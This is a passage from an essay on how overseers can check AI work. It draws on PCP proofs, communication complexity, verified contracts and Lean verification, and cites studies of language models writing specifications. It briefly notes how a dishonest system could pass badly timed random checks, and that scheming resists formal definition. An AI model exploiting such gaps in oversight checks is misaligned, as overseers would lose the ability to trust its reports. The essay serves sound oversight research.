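Checking a certificate still means checking every part. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker reads only a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects a false claim with probability at least one half, whatever the supposed proof contains. After 20 independent checks, a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of being accepted every time.

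Spot checks of an ordinary proof give no such guarantee, because they can easily miss a single false step, as with obfuscated arguments. The new form spreads any error over much of the text. A simple code shows how. Take the strings 101 and 100, which differ in one place out of three. For every possible set of positions, write 1 if the string has an odd number of ones there and 0 if it has an even number:

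| Positions counted | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code for 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The codes differ in four places out of eight. Any two different strings of the same length have codes that differ in exactly half the places, because adding or removing a position where the strings differ always changes whether the two counts match. A checker can also test whether something is a genuine code by reading three entries. For example, the entries for position 1 and position 2 determine the entry for both together.

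This code doubles in length with every extra bit, so it would be far too long for a real proof, but later versions of the theorem use codes that make the proof only moderately longer. More seriously, the theorem applies only to claims with a formal proof, so it can't help with a film review. The checker also still has to read the claim and decide whether it is the right one.

### How much the parts have to report

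Communication complexity, a related branch of mathematics, measures how much information separate parts must report for someone to establish a fact about the whole. Suppose two components of a system each hold an $n$-bit value, and an overseer wants to know whether the values match.

The overseer needs about $n$ bits to be certain. If the first component's report is shorter than that, there are fewer possible reports than possible values, so two different values, $x$ and $y$, produce the same report. When the second component holds $x$, the overseer receives the same reports whether the first holds $x$ or $y$, so it must be wrong in one of those cases.

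If a tiny chance of error is acceptable, 20 bits from each component are enough, even for values a billion bits long. The overseer picks 20 random sets of positions and asks each component whether its value has an odd or even number of ones in each set. As with the code above, two different values give different answers for half of all sets, so they agree on all 20 less than once in a million times. The overseer must choose the sets after the values are fixed, or a dishonest system could prepare two different values that pass. Telling the components which sets were chosen takes extra bits, but with a well-chosen method the number of extra bits grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

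Other facts have no such shortcut. Suppose two agents each use some of a project's $n$ files, and the overseer wants to know whether they use any file in common. In 1987 Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that finding out requires communicating a number of bits proportional to $n$ in the worst case, even if the agents can exchange messages and make random choices. The reason is easiest to see when the first agent sends a single report. The second agent might use only one file, and it could be any of them, so the report has to show whether the first agent uses each file.

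Proving that a clash exists takes much less communication than proving that there is none. With 10,000 files, 14 bits are enough to name one that both agents use, and each agent can then confirm that it uses that file. This favours critics of the kind used in recursive reward modelling, since a critic who finds a clash can demonstrate it briefly. But if the critic reports no clash, the overseer learns only that the critic did not find one.

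These bounds describe the worst case. If each agent uses only five files, it can list them in 70 bits. And if the project assigns half the files to each agent in advance, neither needs to report anything, because each can be checked against its own list.

### Interfaces that make checks composable

Assigning the files works because it changes which combinations are possible. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* examines AI agents whose components each report probabilities. When the final answer simply collects one value from each component, checking the components separately guarantees a consistent whole exactly when every combination of acceptable parts is acceptable. That condition often fails in practice. In 1,876 groups of related questions put to four language models, the combined probabilities were inconsistent in 33% to 94% of groups, depending on how the questions were related.

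The two bits that must have an even sum also fail this condition. If the designers agree that both bits must be 0, each judge can check one bit, and the rule "accept if all parts pass" becomes safe. But the judges now also reject 1, 1, even though its sum is even, much as McCullough's restrictiveness rejects some harmless systems.

In software, such an agreement is called a contract. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets a programmer state what a function requires from its callers and what it ensures in return. The TensorFlow Lite function that divides by `num_splits` could require that `num_splits` is not zero. The verifier would then check the function on that assumption and reject any caller that could not guarantee it. Creed reported such conditions without seeing the callers and left a human auditor to check whether the callers met them.

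Someone has to write contracts that fit together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, removed the contracts from programs made of two to five functions and asked language models to write new ones. In the main set, where each function passed its result to the next, the best model produced a verified program at most 2% of the time, even with eight attempts. On earlier tests with single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that a contract that guaranteed slightly too little often made the proof fail later in the program. For example, if one function guarantees only a non-negative result and the next requires a positive number, the verifier rejects the program, even though each contract looks reasonable.

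The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and later results suggest that models have improved greatly. These failures were also safe, because the verifier rejected the programs. The danger is a contract that is too weak for the program's purpose, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns. If a sorting function's contract requires only that the output be in order, the function could return an empty list every time and still pass.

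Contracts in ordinary language are easier to write, but they lose this protection. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model summarises each function, then uses that summary in place of the function's code when judging the functions that call it. The table compares preliminary results with and without summaries on 897 unsafe and 814 safe programs.

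| Model | Unsafe programs missed, without → with summaries | False alarms, without → with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 → 0 | 153 → 96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44 → 31 | 63 → 137 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 → 25 | 307 → 183 |

Only the strongest model improved without getting worse elsewhere. If a summary leaves out a condition, no verifier rejects it, and the omission can cause errors in every later judgement that relies on the summary.

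### How much AI work could take a checkable form

Most software, arguments and plans lack rules as exact as Lean's, which seems to limit how much these methods can help an overseer. However, the overseer could require AI systems to deliver their work with formal proofs and stated interfaces. This used to be impractical because writing the proofs took people far longer than writing the program, but AI systems can now do much of the proof writing.

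Several results from 2026 support this reply. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports in the talk *Lean* that a general-purpose AI model converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes AI systems that proved properties of cryptographic code already in use, with Lean's kernel checking every proof. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, models translated 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. A program generated the definition of "correct" for each statement, so no person had to write it.

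All three projects had a clear standard to meet. A compression program must reproduce the original file, cryptographic code must match a mathematical definition, and a translation must match its source. Few people could define a faithful book summary as precisely, and a definition of scheming exact enough for a kernel to use would solve much of the problem that a safety assessment is meant to address.

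Local checks can only partly settle whether a plan is safe. A household robot's planner could include a rule that every nearby burner must be off before the robot puts down napkins, and a checker could then confirm each step against a record of what earlier steps had changed. But someone has to list the relevant conditions and make sure the record matches the real kitchen. The Mars Polar Lander's software specification lacked a crucial rule, so a formal proof could have shown that the software met the specification, and the engines would still have shut off too early.
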